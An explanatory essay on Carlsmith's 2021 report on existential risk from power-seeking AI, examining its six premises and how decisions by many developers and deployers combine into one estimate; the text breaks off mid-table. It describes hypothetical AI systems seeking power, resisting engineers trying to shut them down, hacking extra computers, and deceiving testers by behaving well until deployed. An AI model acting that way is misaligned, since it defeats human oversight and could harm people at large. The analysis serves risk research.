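# How Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI combines many developers and deployers into one risk estimate

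## The report's six premises and the ways many actors can be combined into one claim

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith set out and assessed what he sees as the core argument for expecting a catastrophe from AI systems that escape human control. He wrote it as part of the Worldview Investigations project at Open Philanthropy, a US grant-making organisation. In the online post announcing it, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he said the views were "rough", "unstable" and his own, not the institution's. He explained in the comments that people were already devoting a lot of resources to the argument, and that he wanted to state it in pieces small enough for readers to disagree with one at a time.

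Carlsmith asks how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He takes the term from the philosopher Toby Ord, who uses it for a catastrophe that destroys humanity's long-term potential. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers can expect to live to see whether he was right. He put the probability at about 5% in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022.

Carlsmith reached the 5% by multiplying six probabilities. These depend on many separate choices by laboratories, companies, governments and others, whom he calls "relevant actors" but never lists or counts. What the 5% means depends partly on how the six probabilities combine all of these choices.

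### Three definitions

The argument concerns APS systems, which are AI systems that are advanced, planning and strategically aware. An advanced system outperforms the best humans at some task that confers real power today, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. A planning system makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. A strategically aware system has a model good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. AlphaGo, the program that plays Go, plans but is not strategically aware, because its model covers only the game. A system would qualify as APS if it ran a company's long-term strategy better than any human executive and understood what more money or computing power would let it do. Carlsmith also counts many smaller systems working together as an APS system, even if none would qualify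 alone.

Misaligned power-seeking occurs when such a system tries to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend, because of problems with its objectives. If an AI system tries to make money on the stock market but loses it because of a bad forecast, Carlsmith considers the behaviour unintended but not misaligned, because the system's objective was fine. In another of his examples, a system runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because its objectives are faulty, sends electricity to only one of them during certain storms. This behaviour is misaligned and possibly very harmful, but the system is not seeking power in the political sense. It would be if it hacked into extra computers to plan its deliveries better, or resisted when engineers tried to take it off the grid.

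A system is practically PS-aligned (PS for power-seeking) if it does not seek power in misaligned ways on any input it will receive. Full PS-alignment is much more demanding, since it covers every physically possible input. If the grid system would resist its engineers only during a kind of storm that never reaches the region, it is practically but not fully PS-aligned. Practical PS-alignment therefore depends on a system's circumstances. If two utilities install identical copies and only one utility lies in the path of such storms, its copy is not practically PS-aligned, while the other copy is. So the outcome can depend on the deployer, who puts a system to use, as well as on the developer, who builds it, although Carlsmith often treats the two as the same.

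### Six premises and one product

Carlsmith assigns a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability, to each of six premises about the period up to 2070.

| Premise | Credence, given the premises above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would be practically PS-aligned than ones that would not be but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
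| 4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in misaligned ways that collectively cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Some of this power-seeking scales, in aggregate, to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each credence is a conditional probability, the chance that a premise is true if all the earlier ones are. Out of 1,000 imagined futures, people can build APS systems by 2070 in 650. The incentives to build them are strong in 520 (80%) of those. In 208 of the 520, aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones. Trillion-dollar damage follows in about 135 of the 208, and humanity permanently loses power in about 54 of the 135. Carlsmith counts nearly all of these, about 51, as existential catastrophes. The 65% on premise four therefore applies only to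 the 208 futures in which the first three premises hold. Quoting it as the overall chance of such damage from AI by 2070 would overstate his estimate nearly fivefold.

By "incentives" Carlsmith means more than direct demand for APS systems. If people want tables and flammable wood is the cheapest material, he would say there are incentives to make flammable tables, even though nobody wants a fire. Most of his 20% doubt about premise two comes from the chance that collections of specialised systems, without planning or strategic awareness, will do the valuable work instead. Premise three is about relative difficulty, so it can be true even if alignment is only moderately hard, provided that a tempting, misaligned system is far easier to produce. He found that relative difficulty hard to judge, which is part of why he stays at 40%.

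Carlsmith asks readers not to put too much weight on any of these numbers. His low-end and high-end estimates for each premise multiply to about 1% and about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was considering at the time. Some commenters on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* worried that forecasters who break a claim into many steps tend to give each step a middling probability, so the product shrinks as steps are added. Carlsmith acknowledges this danger but replies that a single overall forecast can hide how many separate things have to happen. As a check, he recast the argument in three premises, with credences of 65%, 35% and 20%. These multiply to about 4.6%, which he also rounds to 5%, though he admits the check is weak because he had grown used to thinking in six steps.

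The May 2022 revision is harder to interpret because Carlsmith gave a new total without new credences for the premises, so readers can't tell from the report which premises he had changed his mind about. Fairly modest changes would be enough to produce the new total. Raising premises three and five from 40% to 56% each, with the others fixed, gives just over 10%.

Much earlier writing on AI risk focused on one project racing ahead and taking control of everything. Carlsmith says he is less focused than some on scenarios "in which one actor comes to dominate the world". The premises behind the figure neither assume nor exclude such a world, and they also have to hold in one where many developers have comparable systems.

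The other limit is that the product is a lower bound for the risk it describes, because the conclusion could come true even if a premise were false. Someone might build a dangerous APS system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. A system might escape from a laboratory that never meant to deploy it. Systems too limited to count as APS might also seek power. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases, which puts roughly a sixth to a quarter of the total outside the six premises. In the forum discussion he gave a looser limit, saying that he did not see them making up more than about half of the risk. Calling the product a lower bound does not imply that he chose cautious credences. The figure also excludes catastrophes without misaligned power-seeking, such as one in which AI systems give too much power to the wrong people.

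### From many actors to one claim

The six premises are general claims, for example that incentives are strong, that some systems do damage, or that humanity loses power, and none refers to a particular company or country. To assign a probability to any of them, a forecaster has to decide, explicitly or not, how the behaviour of many separate actors combines into one fact about the world. That choice can affect the probability more than the estimate of how any single actor will behave.

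Suppose each of the ten boats in a convoy has a 10% chance of springing a leak on a voyage, independently of the others. "The convoy leaks" could mean that at least one boat leaks or that all ten do. The chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, while the chance that all ten leak is one in ten billion.

The first reading follows the any-one rule, under which a claim about many actors is true if at least one of them does the thing. If each boat still has a 10% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one leaks rises to 88% with twenty boats and to more than 99% with fifty. This assumes that the boats leak independently. If one yard built them all with the same bad seam, they will tend to leak together or stay dry together, and in the extreme case the chance of a leak somewhere is only 10%, however many boats there are.

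Emissions follow a different rule, the total rule, under which the claim is true if the combined effect of everyone's actions passes a threshold, even if no single actor's does. Say a lake can absorb 100 tonnes of a pollutant a year, and sixty factories each discharge 2 tonnes. A forecaster who asked whether any one factory would exceed the limit would answer no, but together they discharge 120 tonnes and the lake dies. A single factory that discharged 110 tonnes would also satisfy the rule. Responsibility is hard to assign when many factories contribute, because each owner can truthfully say that the lake would have died even if their factory had closed.

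Forecasters often treat many actors as one, with a single set of beliefs and aims. A bank does this when it assesses a couple's mortgage application against one household budget, though both partners earn the money and may disagree about how to spend it. This simplification is reasonable while the partners share their information and broadly want the same things, but it fails when one has debts the other doesn't know about. Carlsmith openly adopts it at one point, in his analysis of the decision to deploy. Applied to the convoy, it would give 10%, the figure for a single boat, which is correct only if all ten boats share the same fate.

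The remaining rules matter most when the question is whether people can prevent or repair a harm. Suppose several villages lie behind one dyke, and each must maintain its own stretch. If one village lets its stretch decay, the sea floods them all. Under the all-must rule, an effort like this succeeds only if every relevant actor does its part. The any-one rule describes the same situation in terms of failure, since the dyke fails if any one stretch fails. If ten villages are each 90% reliable, independently of one another, they keep the sea out only about 35% of the time.

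Economists call this a weakest-link good. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, credits the idea and the example to a 1983 paper by Jack Hirshleifer, who imagined a low-lying island named Anarchia where each inhabitant builds part of the sea wall and the lowest part determines how well everyone is protected. This can be written as G = min{gᵢ}, where gᵢ is what person i contributes and G is what everyone receives. In a two-person version that Brooks reproduces, contributing costs each person 1, and each receives 2 if both contribute. Someone who contributes alone loses 1. Each does best by matching the other, so the pair can settle into both building or neither building.

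Brooks then points out a flaw in the example. A nervous islander can build a wall around all of his own land, including the side facing his neighbour. On a square island split between two people, walling each share separately takes five side-lengths of wall, while a shared sea wall takes four. The separate walls use more material, but the nervous islander stays dry whatever his neighbour does. The all-must rule therefore applies only where it is physically impossible for people to protect themselves separately, which has to be checked case by case.

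With a vaccine, one success can be enough. If ten laboratories each have an independent 10% chance of developing one, the chance that the world gets a vaccine is again about 65%. If all ten had to succeed, it would be one in ten billion. Each additional capable actor therefore improves the odds, whereas each additional village makes the dyke less safe. Economists call this a best-shot good because the best single effort determines what everyone receives. The temptation to do nothing is stronger than on the island, because a laboratory still benefits if another succeeds.

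The rule also requires that the successful laboratory share its vaccine and that the vaccine keep working. If an eleventh laboratory keeps accidentally releasing new strains, one success does not protect anyone for long, and safety again depends on every laboratory being careful.

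## The decision to deploy: one decision-maker first, many actors afterwards

An AI system can do the damage described in premise four only after someone puts it to use or lets it escape. Carlsmith covers this step in section 5 of his report. He first analyses the decision as if one person were making it, then adds the differences between actors. Most of his case for expecting a bad decision comes from those differences.

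### Attractive to whom?

Carlsmith writes of "strong incentives" in premise two and of misaligned systems that are "superficially attractive to deploy" in premise three, but he does not specify who would find them attractive. A system could attract almost every company in an industry or only the most reckless one, and a forecaster would give these cases very different probabilities.

In premise two, Carlsmith seems to mean broad demand. He asks whether relevant actors would have strong incentives to build APS systems "especially on a widespread scale", and he thinks they would, mainly because such systems would be useful. Running a company or managing a series of experiments takes planning and an understanding of how the world works, so anyone who wants to automate such work has a reason to want an APS system. He gives less weight to two other possibilities. Training a general planner and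 then specialising it might be the cheapest way to automate many tasks. Planning might also emerge in a system trained for something else, such as predicting text, and its developers might not be able to tell that they had built an APS system.

Premise three requires less. When Carlsmith explains his credences, he describes the misaligned systems as "tempting—to some at least", and he names variation in caution as one reason people might knowingly take the risk. This comes close to the any-one rule, because a system that nine companies would reject can still count as attractive if a tenth would use it.

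In Carlsmith's estimates, the attraction of deploying misaligned systems also depends on demand. His three-premise version of the argument does not first assume strong incentives, and there he gives 35% to the claim that aligned systems would be much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones. He explains that a misaligned system is less likely to look attractive when people have little reason to build one. He gives 80% to strong incentives (premise two) and 40% to the claim if incentives are strong (premise three). Together, these figures imply a probability of about 15% for the claim if incentives are weak, since 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.35.

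Having many different actors therefore makes both premise three and premise four more likely. Carlsmith's credence in premise four is conditional on premise three, so he is not counting the same thing twice. But a reader who expects that only three cautious companies will ever build APS systems should lower both credences.

### One moment and one decision-maker

Carlsmith opens section 5 with a reason for optimism, which is that people have strong incentives not to use or release dangerous technology. If engineers could not stop planes from crashing, people would stop flying. If house-cleaning robots kept killing cats, their makers would struggle to sell them. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing faced about $20 billion in direct costs and lost tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Anyone who builds a doomsday virus has a strong personal interest in keeping it in the laboratory. Carlsmith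 therefore has to explain why anyone would deploy an AI system that will seek power against its designers' wishes. His answer is that the dangerous systems will be the ones that work well enough to be worth using.

Carlsmith defines deployment as the point at which a system leaves the lab or testing environment and gains influence in the world, even if it only gives advice that people follow. He acknowledges that deployment is often gradual, with many small decisions to give a system more influence. OpenAI, for instance, first gave a few people access to its language model GPT-3 and later offered wider access through a channel it still controlled. For simplicity, he treats deployment as a single moment, like a product launch.

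Treating deployment as a single moment also simplifies who makes the decision. A hospital might let a system draft medication orders, later let it send them, and later still let it choose the suppliers. If a different manager approves each step, no one ever decides to put the system in charge of the hospital's drug supply. Carlsmith's simplification replaces these managers with one person who sees the whole change and approves it.

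The launch date matters to Carlsmith because it separates failures during testing from failures in use. He uses the term "bad input" for an input that would lead a system to seek power in misaligned ways. If a system receives one during testing, its developers have a better chance of noticing and containing the problem. Otherwise, it may behave perfectly until customers start using it. A system might also seek power during testing without anyone noticing, for example by deceiving its trainers. Carlsmith expects systems to make fewer visible mistakes when seeking power as they get better at predicting the consequences of their actions, although people may also get better at catching them. A clean test record could therefore mean either that the system is safe or that it is good at avoiding detection.

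His second simplification is to treat the people deciding as a single decision-maker. He imagines a group at a laboratory, company or government choosing whether to deploy a system or do something else, such as run more tests, retrain it or scrap the project. He assumes that the system is in fact practically PS-misaligned, which the group may not know. The group's members would probably disagree about the risks and rewards, but he writes that "for simplicity I'll treat the relevant decision-makers as unified".

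The unified group's decision depends on how likely it thinks the system is to be aligned, and on what it expects to gain or lose in each case. Carlsmith shows the gains and losses in a diagram.

| | If the system is practically PS-aligned | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Profit, power, solving social problems, prestige, scientific discovery, keeping up with competitors or deploying before them | Some profit and usefulness in the short term, perhaps with failures that the group expects to be small |
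| Costs | Not discussed | Poor sales of an unreliable product, legal and reputational costs, harm to the group and its loved ones, harm to society |

The group's estimate of the risk depends on how much effort it puts into testing, how good its tests are, how well it can predict the conditions the system will face, and whether the system deceives it. Experience with earlier alignment problems and the group's general judgement also matter.

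Carlsmith gives no equation, but his diagram amounts to

V = p × B₁ + (1 − p) × (B₂ − C)

where p is the group's probability that the system is aligned, B₁ is the benefit if it is, B₂ is the benefit the group would still get if it isn't, and C is the cost the group would bear in that case. The group deploys if V is higher than the value of its best alternative.

Suppose a company thinks its system is 95% likely to be aligned. An aligned system would earn it $10 billion. A misaligned one would earn $6 billion before the misalignment was discovered, then cost the company $60 billion in fines, lawsuits and cancelled orders. The expected value of deploying is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (6 − 60), or $6.8 billion. If the only alternative is to scrap the project, the company deploys, and it would do so at any estimated risk of misalignment below about 16%. Since Carlsmith assumes that the system is misaligned,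 the company will lose $54 billion, even though deploying looked sensible beforehand.

### Externalities and competition

The company counts only the costs it cares about. If a misaligned system would also do $500 billion of damage to everyone else, a 5% risk means $25 billion of expected damage, more than three times what the company expects to gain. Deploying can therefore be rational for the company even when it is a terrible choice for the world. Carlsmith compares this with carbon emissions, but he notes that an AI disaster could also hurt the people who caused it, and much sooner than emissions would.

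Carlsmith thinks that personal danger deters people less than it seems to, because one deployment may add only a little to the total risk. A decision-maker who would never accept a 10% chance of disaster might accept one in ten thousand, and many actors could each take that risk repeatedly. Some might knowingly accept a larger risk. People have risked their lives for power, military victory, ideology and scientific discovery, so he is not persuaded that nobody would deploy a system that might kill them.

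Carlsmith still counts power-seeking as misaligned if designers foresee it, don't want it and deploy anyway, though he admits he has no principled way to draw this line. Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed the draft at Open Philanthropy's request, wrote in *Alignment report reviewer questions* that the report's discussion of why people might use systems they know to be misaligned changed his views more than any other part.

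Competition can change a decision even if nobody's view of the risk changes. Suppose the company could spend another year on tests and repairs, which would cut the risk of misalignment from 5% to 1%. If no rival is close, the delay reduces its earnings by $1 billion whether or not the system is aligned. Waiting is worth 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × (5 − 60), or about $8.4 billion, compared with $6.8 billion for launching now. If a rival launches first and halves the company's earnings, waiting is worth only about $4.4 billion. The company expects to do better by launching now if it thinks the chance of being beaten is above about 39%.

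The rival can make the same calculation. Each company then has a reason to launch early because it fears the other will, and each early launch makes that fear more reasonable. Carlsmith describes a feedback loop of this kind, in which competitors must keep accepting more risk or drop out of the race.

He points out that companies in many industries benefit from being first but still don't neglect safety. Drug companies gain a lot from reaching the market before their competitors, yet they have not abandoned safety testing. He suggests this is because market pressure, regulation and legal liability set a minimum standard. In the example, raising the cost of a misaligned launch from $60 billion to a little over $120 billion would make the company wait even if it were certain that a rival would launch first. But a company worth less than $120 billion could not pay, which limits what fines alone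 can achieve. Carlsmith leaves open how strong competition between AI developers will be, and says that game-theoretic models can't determine this.

### Variation among actors

Once some actors can build APS systems, Carlsmith expects more to gain that ability over time unless someone works to prevent it. Without significant coordination, these actors will differ in their beliefs, values and incentives. Some will be overconfident about their systems, or dismissive of the harm a misaligned one could do. Others will care more about profit, or work in countries with weaker regulation. Even if most are careful, he thinks some plausibly won't be, so having more actors raises the chance of a failure.

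In a footnote, he compares this with the winner's curse. When several companies bid for an oil field of uncertain value, the highest bidder is often the one that overestimated the value most, so winning suggests that it paid too much.

The same can happen with deployment. Suppose five laboratories study the same misaligned system, and the available evidence supports a 20% risk. Their estimates are 5%, 12%, 20%, 28% and 35%, which average 20%. If each laboratory has the costs and benefits of the company above, and its only alternative is to scrap the system, it will deploy if its estimate is below about 16%, so two of the five will deploy. A single decision-maker who pooled the five estimates would get 20% and would not deploy. So a group whose judgement is accurate on average can still produce a bad deployment if each member can act on its own estimate.

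Garfinkel summarized the argument similarly in *Alignment report reviewer questions*. He wrote that as more groups make independent decisions about APS systems, it becomes more likely that one will go ahead, because it becomes more likely that one is badly calibrated or has extreme preferences. Carlsmith replied that the summary was basically in line with what he meant. However, his account of competition suggests that the decisions won't be fully independent, since actors who don't coordinate can still influence one another. One launch gives rivals a reason to follow, and fear that a rival will launch can lead an actor to launch first.

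The safety of different developers' systems can also be correlated. If aligning APS systems is easy, even careless developers will build safe ones, and having more developers adds little risk. Even a few developers could be dangerous if nobody knows how to align these systems, because careful developers will build misaligned ones too. The number of developers matters most between these extremes, where alignment is possible but takes time, money or restraint. Carlsmith therefore limits his claim to cases where developers' systems are not all safe by default. If premise three holds, the easy case is already unlikely.

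Another reviewer, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, found it implausible that many different AI systems would all be misaligned in a way that stopped them from keeping one another in check. Carlsmith replied that these failures have an obvious common cause. If the world has not worked out how to align APS systems, everyone who builds them will build misaligned ones. A partial solution might not help much if it works only on weaker systems or makes a system much less useful, because developers who adopt it will fall behind. He added that his argument does not assume the systems would conspire to deceive people.

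The least cautious developers might also end up with the strongest systems, because work on alignment takes effort away from capabilities. Others might respond by lowering their own standards. Carlsmith describes how a developer could deploy a system that fails the developer's own safety tests because it expects a competitor's system to be worse. If other developers refuse to do this, the careless one may pull ahead. Carlsmith also thinks responsible actors may tend to have more money and talent, which could weaken this effect.

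### Why a misaligned system might pass its tests

Even a reckless company has little use for a system that ignores instructions or tries to cheat its way to a reward, and Carlsmith expects such companies to test extensively. Testing removes many misaligned systems before anyone has to decide whether to deploy them. The systems that remain will have proved useful, which makes them harder to turn down.

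He illustrates this with a thought experiment in which scientists engineer chimpanzees that are smarter than humans, keep them in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for solving problems. The chimpanzees can design vaccines and winning business strategies, but they have no wish to help people and would seize power if it got them more food. Then a pandemic begins. Carlsmith thinks that people would find it very hard not to use the chimpanzees. Candidates who refused their help would lose elections to those who accepted it, and companies would fall behind their competitors. As people put the chimpanzees to work in more places, the chimpanzees would have more opportunities to take power.

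Carlsmith pointed out in his reply to Aschenbrenner that the chimpanzees don't need to lie for this to happen. They could gain a great deal of power just by being useful to people who know the danger and accept it.

Deception would make the decision harder. An APS system with long-term objectives might understand that it will have more influence once it is deployed, and so behave well until then. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to show crude versions of this, like children's lies that adults see through. Learning to catch those lies may not prepare people for a system that is much more strategic than they are and would have a reason to make them think they had solved the problem. If good test results can't settle whether a system is safe, the decision depends more on how much risk each actor will tolerate.

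In his summary in section 5.4, Carlsmith's main concern is that "an increasingly large number of relevant actors", with different beliefs, incentives and levels of responsibility, will be increasingly drawn to systems that seem useful and behave well in tests. He does not expect people to deploy misaligned systems that are obviously useless. But if systems that seem useful and well-behaved are much easier to build than fully aligned ones, he expects some of the systems that people want to deploy to be capable of misaligned power-seeking. Because developers can't foresee every input, he also expects some of that power-seeking to occur. Both steps follow the any-one rule. He uses unified decision-makers to explain how one bad deployment could happen, but his conclusion doesn't depend on everyone reasoning as they do.

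### Developers and deployers

Carlsmith also merges the company that builds a system with the one that uses it. At one point he writes of a single "developer/deployer" that would bear the consequences of a safety failure. But the two often have different information and powers. A developer can retrain a system and knows how it performed in tests, while a deployer knows what work the system will do and what it will have access to.

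One model can be practically PS-aligned with one deployer and not with another, as with the two utilities and their identical grid systems. Suppose a developer sells the same model to a drug company, which runs it on computers with no internet connection, and to a trading firm, which gives it a bank account. If the model would seek power only when it had a chance to move money unnoticed, only the trading firm would have a misaligned system. In section 5.2, Carlsmith assumes that a system is misaligned and asks why someone would deploy it, but here that assumption would hold only for the trading firm.

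A single actor that both developed and deployed the model would know the test results and the conditions of use, and would bear the losses of both roles. A separate developer might sell the model without asking how the trading firm plans to use it, while the firm assumes the developer has made it safe. Treating them as one can therefore make the decision to deploy look better informed and more careful than it is.

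The simplification is more reasonable when the developer keeps control of access. If the trading firm uses the model through the developer's own servers, the developer can monitor the firm's use, limit it or cut it off. The developer loses most of these options if it gives the firm a copy to run itself.

Merging developers and deployers also affects how many actors are counted. In section 5.3.2, Carlsmith starts with the actors who can create APS systems and expects their number to grow. But a developer with a thousand customers counts as one actor, even though a thousand organisations decide what the model can do and what inputs it receives. More customers mean more chances of a bad input, even if no one else learns to build such a model. The customers' risks are not independent, since their copies share the same flaws, and a repair by the developer could help all of them.

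How customers use the model would not matter if it were fully PS-aligned, because no input would cause it to seek power in misaligned ways. Carlsmith expects full alignment to be very difficult, so customer use still matters.

Carlsmith says in a footnote that he is concerned with aligning AI systems with the intentions of a designer or group of designers. The researcher Andrew Critch argues that the field should focus on cases with many human stakeholders and many AI systems. Carlsmith disagrees, and says he would feel substantially better if people could solve the simpler problem. A solution would certainly help the developer of the model above, but whether every developer and customer would pay to use it depends on the competitive pressures he describes in section 5.3.

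### Cost-benefit reasoning and bias

Carlsmith collected the published reviews in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, with a table of each reviewer's probabilities and main objections. According to his summary, Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, thought the report's discussion of deployment focused too much on rational cost-benefit analysis and not enough on biases.

In partial reply, Carlsmith calls the framework a "toy model" in a footnote and says that decision-makers need not calculate expected value explicitly. The framework also allows for bad judgement, since a group can be overconfident, fail to look for evidence, or be fooled by a system. He lists the thrill of scientific discovery among the benefits that might tempt people to deploy, and he expects some actors to dismiss the danger because it sounds like science fiction.

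Nanda's objection still points to a weakness in the framework. In Carlsmith's diagram, the group's estimate of the risk and its view of the benefits are separate inputs. In practice, people who stand to make $10 billion from a system may find it easier to believe it is safe. A larger potential profit would then affect the decision twice, by making success more valuable and failure seem less likely. More tests may not help if the people reading the results want a particular answer.

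Biases also affect how much difference the number of actors makes. If each laboratory has its own blind spots, adding laboratories makes it more likely that one will badly underestimate the risk. If they all hire from the same places, read the same research and want the same prize, they may make the same mistake, and even a few laboratories could be dangerous. If enthusiasm halves each of the five laboratories' risk estimates, to 2.5%, 6%, 10%, 14% and 17.5%, four of them deploy the system instead of two. A single decision-maker who averaged these estimates would also deploy it, because the average is now 10%.

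## Premise four: adding up the damage done by many systems

Premise four requires that deployed misaligned systems cause more than $1 trillion in damage, so deployment alone doesn't satisfy it. Carlsmith words the premise in several ways in his report. The word "collectively," which he leaves out of the abstract, means that the threshold applies to the systems' combined damage.

### The wording and the threshold

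In the abstract, Carlsmith writes that some misaligned systems will "seek power over humans in high-impact ways". He gives no dollar figure there, and a reader could easily picture one or two systems that each do something enormous. In the introduction, he explains high impact as "say, collectively causing >$1 trillion dollars of damage" (in 2021 dollars, according to a footnote). He keeps "collectively" in section 8, where he gives the premise a 65% probability, and in the appendix, where he reverses the argument and puts 35% on the premise being false. The three-premise version in the same appendix omits the trillion-dollar threshold and goes straight from misaligned systems to disempowerment.

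Because premise four includes the word "collectively," it follows the total rule. Suppose misaligned power-seeking causes 201 separate incidents by 2070, each costing $5 billion. The total is $1.005 trillion, and the premise requires more than $1 trillion, so it is true. Someone who has read only the abstract might look for a single high-impact incident, find none, and call the premise false.

Other passages confirm that Carlsmith meant total damage. When he explains his credence, he describes failures on the scale of trillions of dollars "in combination". In section 5.3.1, he writes that the behaviour of many uncoordinated systems can add up to a catastrophe even if no single system or deployment causes it.

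He gives three past disasters for scale, also in 2021 dollars. Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion, so the trillion-dollar threshold is a little over six times that. The Chernobyl disaster, at a single badly run reactor, cost about $770 billion, or roughly three quarters of the threshold. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers put the cost of Covid-19 in the United States alone at about $16 trillion.

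Apart from the 2070 deadline, the premise doesn't limit how slowly the damage can build up. Losses of $34 billion a year from 2040 to 2070 would be enough, though each year's losses would be only about a fifth of those from Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith probably has something more alarming in mind, since he says that things would be "looking dire" in a world with this much damage, which fits a run of escalating failures better than thirty years of steady losses. He also writes "say" before the $1 trillion threshold, which suggests that he means it as an illustration, and he warns that his premises aren't precise enough for a prediction market.

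Only damage from misaligned power-seeking counts towards the trillion-dollar threshold. Thefts by criminals using an obedient system and losses from a bad forecast don't count. Damage by a system that escapes from a laboratory presumably counts, because Carlsmith calls such an escape "unintentional deployment".

The premise doesn't mention developers. One developer might sell a model to 3,000 companies, and its copies might do $400 million of damage at each. Or 300 developers might each build one system that does $4 billion of damage. The damage totals $1.2 trillion in both cases, which makes premise four true. A government trying to prevent the damage could deal with one company in the first case but would have to deal with 300 in the second.

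### The reasons for 65%

In section 8, Carlsmith explains his credence in a few paragraphs, giving some reasons about what each actor will do and others about what the world will do collectively.

| Reason | Effect on the credence | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| If the earlier premises hold, people are probably building misaligned systems that some will want to use | Raises it | The technology and its appeal |
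| Actors vary widely in caution, and the less responsible ones will probably use APS systems despite the risk | Raises it | Each actor separately |
| Other actors will feel pressure to do the same or fall behind | Raises it | How actors affect one another |
| Countries seem unlikely to coordinate, or to make actors bear the costs they impose on others | Raises it | The world's joint response |
| Warning shots will probably come first, and people may respond to them adequately | Lowers it | The world's joint response |
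| The systems may have limited capabilities or pursue only short-term objectives | Lowers it | The systems themselves |
| Failures on this scale are major mistakes, which relevant actors have strong incentives to avoid | Lowers it | Each actor separately |

Carlsmith is pessimistic about making actors bear the consequences of these failures because he thinks the greatest harm falls on the long-term future, and people who don't exist yet can't sue a company or refuse to buy its products.

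Carlsmith doesn't say how much of the 35% comes from each of the three reasons for doubt, and they don't apply equally to every kind of failure. The point about incentives is strongest when one actor could cause the whole trillion dollars of damage by itself, since almost any company would want to avoid that. It is weaker when many actors each cause a small part of the damage. Suppose a system earns its owner $12 billion, does $5 billion of damage, and the owner pays for all of it. The owner is still $7 billion better off for having deployed it. If 201 companies do the same, they cause just over $1 trillion of damage. That makes premise four true even though every company profits, because the benefits aren't subtracted from the damage.

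Limited capabilities have a similar weakness. They might keep any one system from doing more than $5 billion in damage, but they don't limit the number of systems.

Warning shots help most when the damage comes from many small failures, because people have time to learn from them. Carlsmith argues that a misaligned APS system resembles an escaped engineered virus more than a collapsed bridge, since it may spread and become harder to stop, which leaves less room for trial and error. But he adds in a footnote that the stakes of each deployment are much lower if the harm it can do is limited. Hundreds of $5 billion incidents would give people many chances to change course before the total reached $1 trillion, while a first serious failure that cost $2 trillion would give them none.

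The 35% therefore covers both the hope that no actor will be reckless enough to cause an enormous failure and the hope that people will react in time to a series of smaller ones. Someone who doubts only one of these has reason to raise the 65%, but by how much depends on which kind of failure they expect.

### Correction begins in premise four

Carlsmith discusses correction, meaning the detection and stopping of misaligned power-seeking, in section 6, between the sections on deployment and catastrophe. But his credence in premise four already accounts for some correction, so premise five doesn't cover all of it. In explaining premise four, he discusses warning shots and writes that the premise "requires that we haven't responded to those adequately". His 65% credence in premise four is therefore lower than it would be if he expected no useful response.

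Of the 1,000 imagined futures, the first three premises hold in 208, and premise four fails in about 73 of those. In some of the 73, people acted on warning shots. In others, the systems were too limited to do much harm, or actors were careful from the start. Premise five then fails in about 81 of the remaining 135. In many of those 81, people also regained control, but only after the damage had passed $1 trillion. To find how often correction succeeds in the estimate, a reader has to look in both groups.

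Because the threshold for premise four is an amount of money, the premise can be true even if people correct every failure. If they shut down 300 systems, each after it has done $4 billion of damage, the total is $1.2 trillion. For the premise to be false, the response to early failures must also prevent later ones.

Carlsmith thinks that after serious incidents, companies might recall products, governments might pass laws or reach international agreements, and safety standards might change. He thinks it plausible that the world will see increasingly severe failures, such as AI systems stealing money or seizing control of infrastructure, and still contain them.

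How fast such changes work matters a great deal. As an illustration, with numbers that are not his, suppose misaligned systems do $100 billion of damage in the first year, and reforms cut the damage by a fraction r every year after that. The total can never exceed

100 + 100(1 − r) + 100(1 − r)² + … = 100 / r

in billions of dollars. If reforms cut the damage by 20% a year, the total stays below $500 billion and premise four is false. At 10% a year the total creeps towards $1 trillion without passing it. At 5% it passes $1 trillion in the fourteenth year. In all three cases the damage falls every year, and people could fairly say that the problem was improving.

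Correction affects both premise four and premise five, so a reader can count the same optimism twice. Someone who trusts governments to respond well to early incidents might lower premise four from 65% to 45%, which reduces the chance that the first five premises all hold from 5.4% to about 3.7%. Lowering premise five from 40% to 25% for the same reason reduces it further, to about 2.3%. But premise five's probability applies only to futures where the early response has already failed. Governments in those futures have proved less reliable than this person hoped, so the second reduction needs a separate reason. Carlsmith warns about this kind of error in general terms, noting that people may find it hard to imagine updating on the truth of earlier premises.

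A trillion dollars of losses might frighten governments into acting when smaller losses had not. Similarly, Aschenbrenner says in *Alignment report reviewer questions* that his arguments about correction don't necessarily make a catastrophe on the scale of climate change less likely, but that if an AI system started causing that much damage, people would very likely be able to stop it from taking over the world. Someone who agreed with him could keep the 65% for premise four and lower only their credence in premise five.

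### One credence and several possible worlds

The 65% could apply to a world with one dangerous actor or many. The figures for individual actors in the following examples are illustrative and don't come from Carlsmith's report. The examples assume at first that any one failure would do more than a trillion dollars of damage, so premise four is true if at least one actor fails.

If ten independent actors each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 65%, as with the ten boats in the convoy. A single actor with a 65% chance of failing gives the same figure. So do ten actors with a 65% chance each who always fail together, for example because they all rely on the same faulty alignment method. Ten independent actors, nine with a 3% chance of failing and one with a 54% chance, would be closer to Carlsmith's description of a few irresponsible actors among many careful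 ones. The chance that none of these ten fails is 0.97⁹ × 0.46, or 35%, so the chance that at least one fails is again 65%.

These worlds respond very differently to the same effort.

| World | Chance of a failure now | If one actor halves its risk | If every actor halves its risk |
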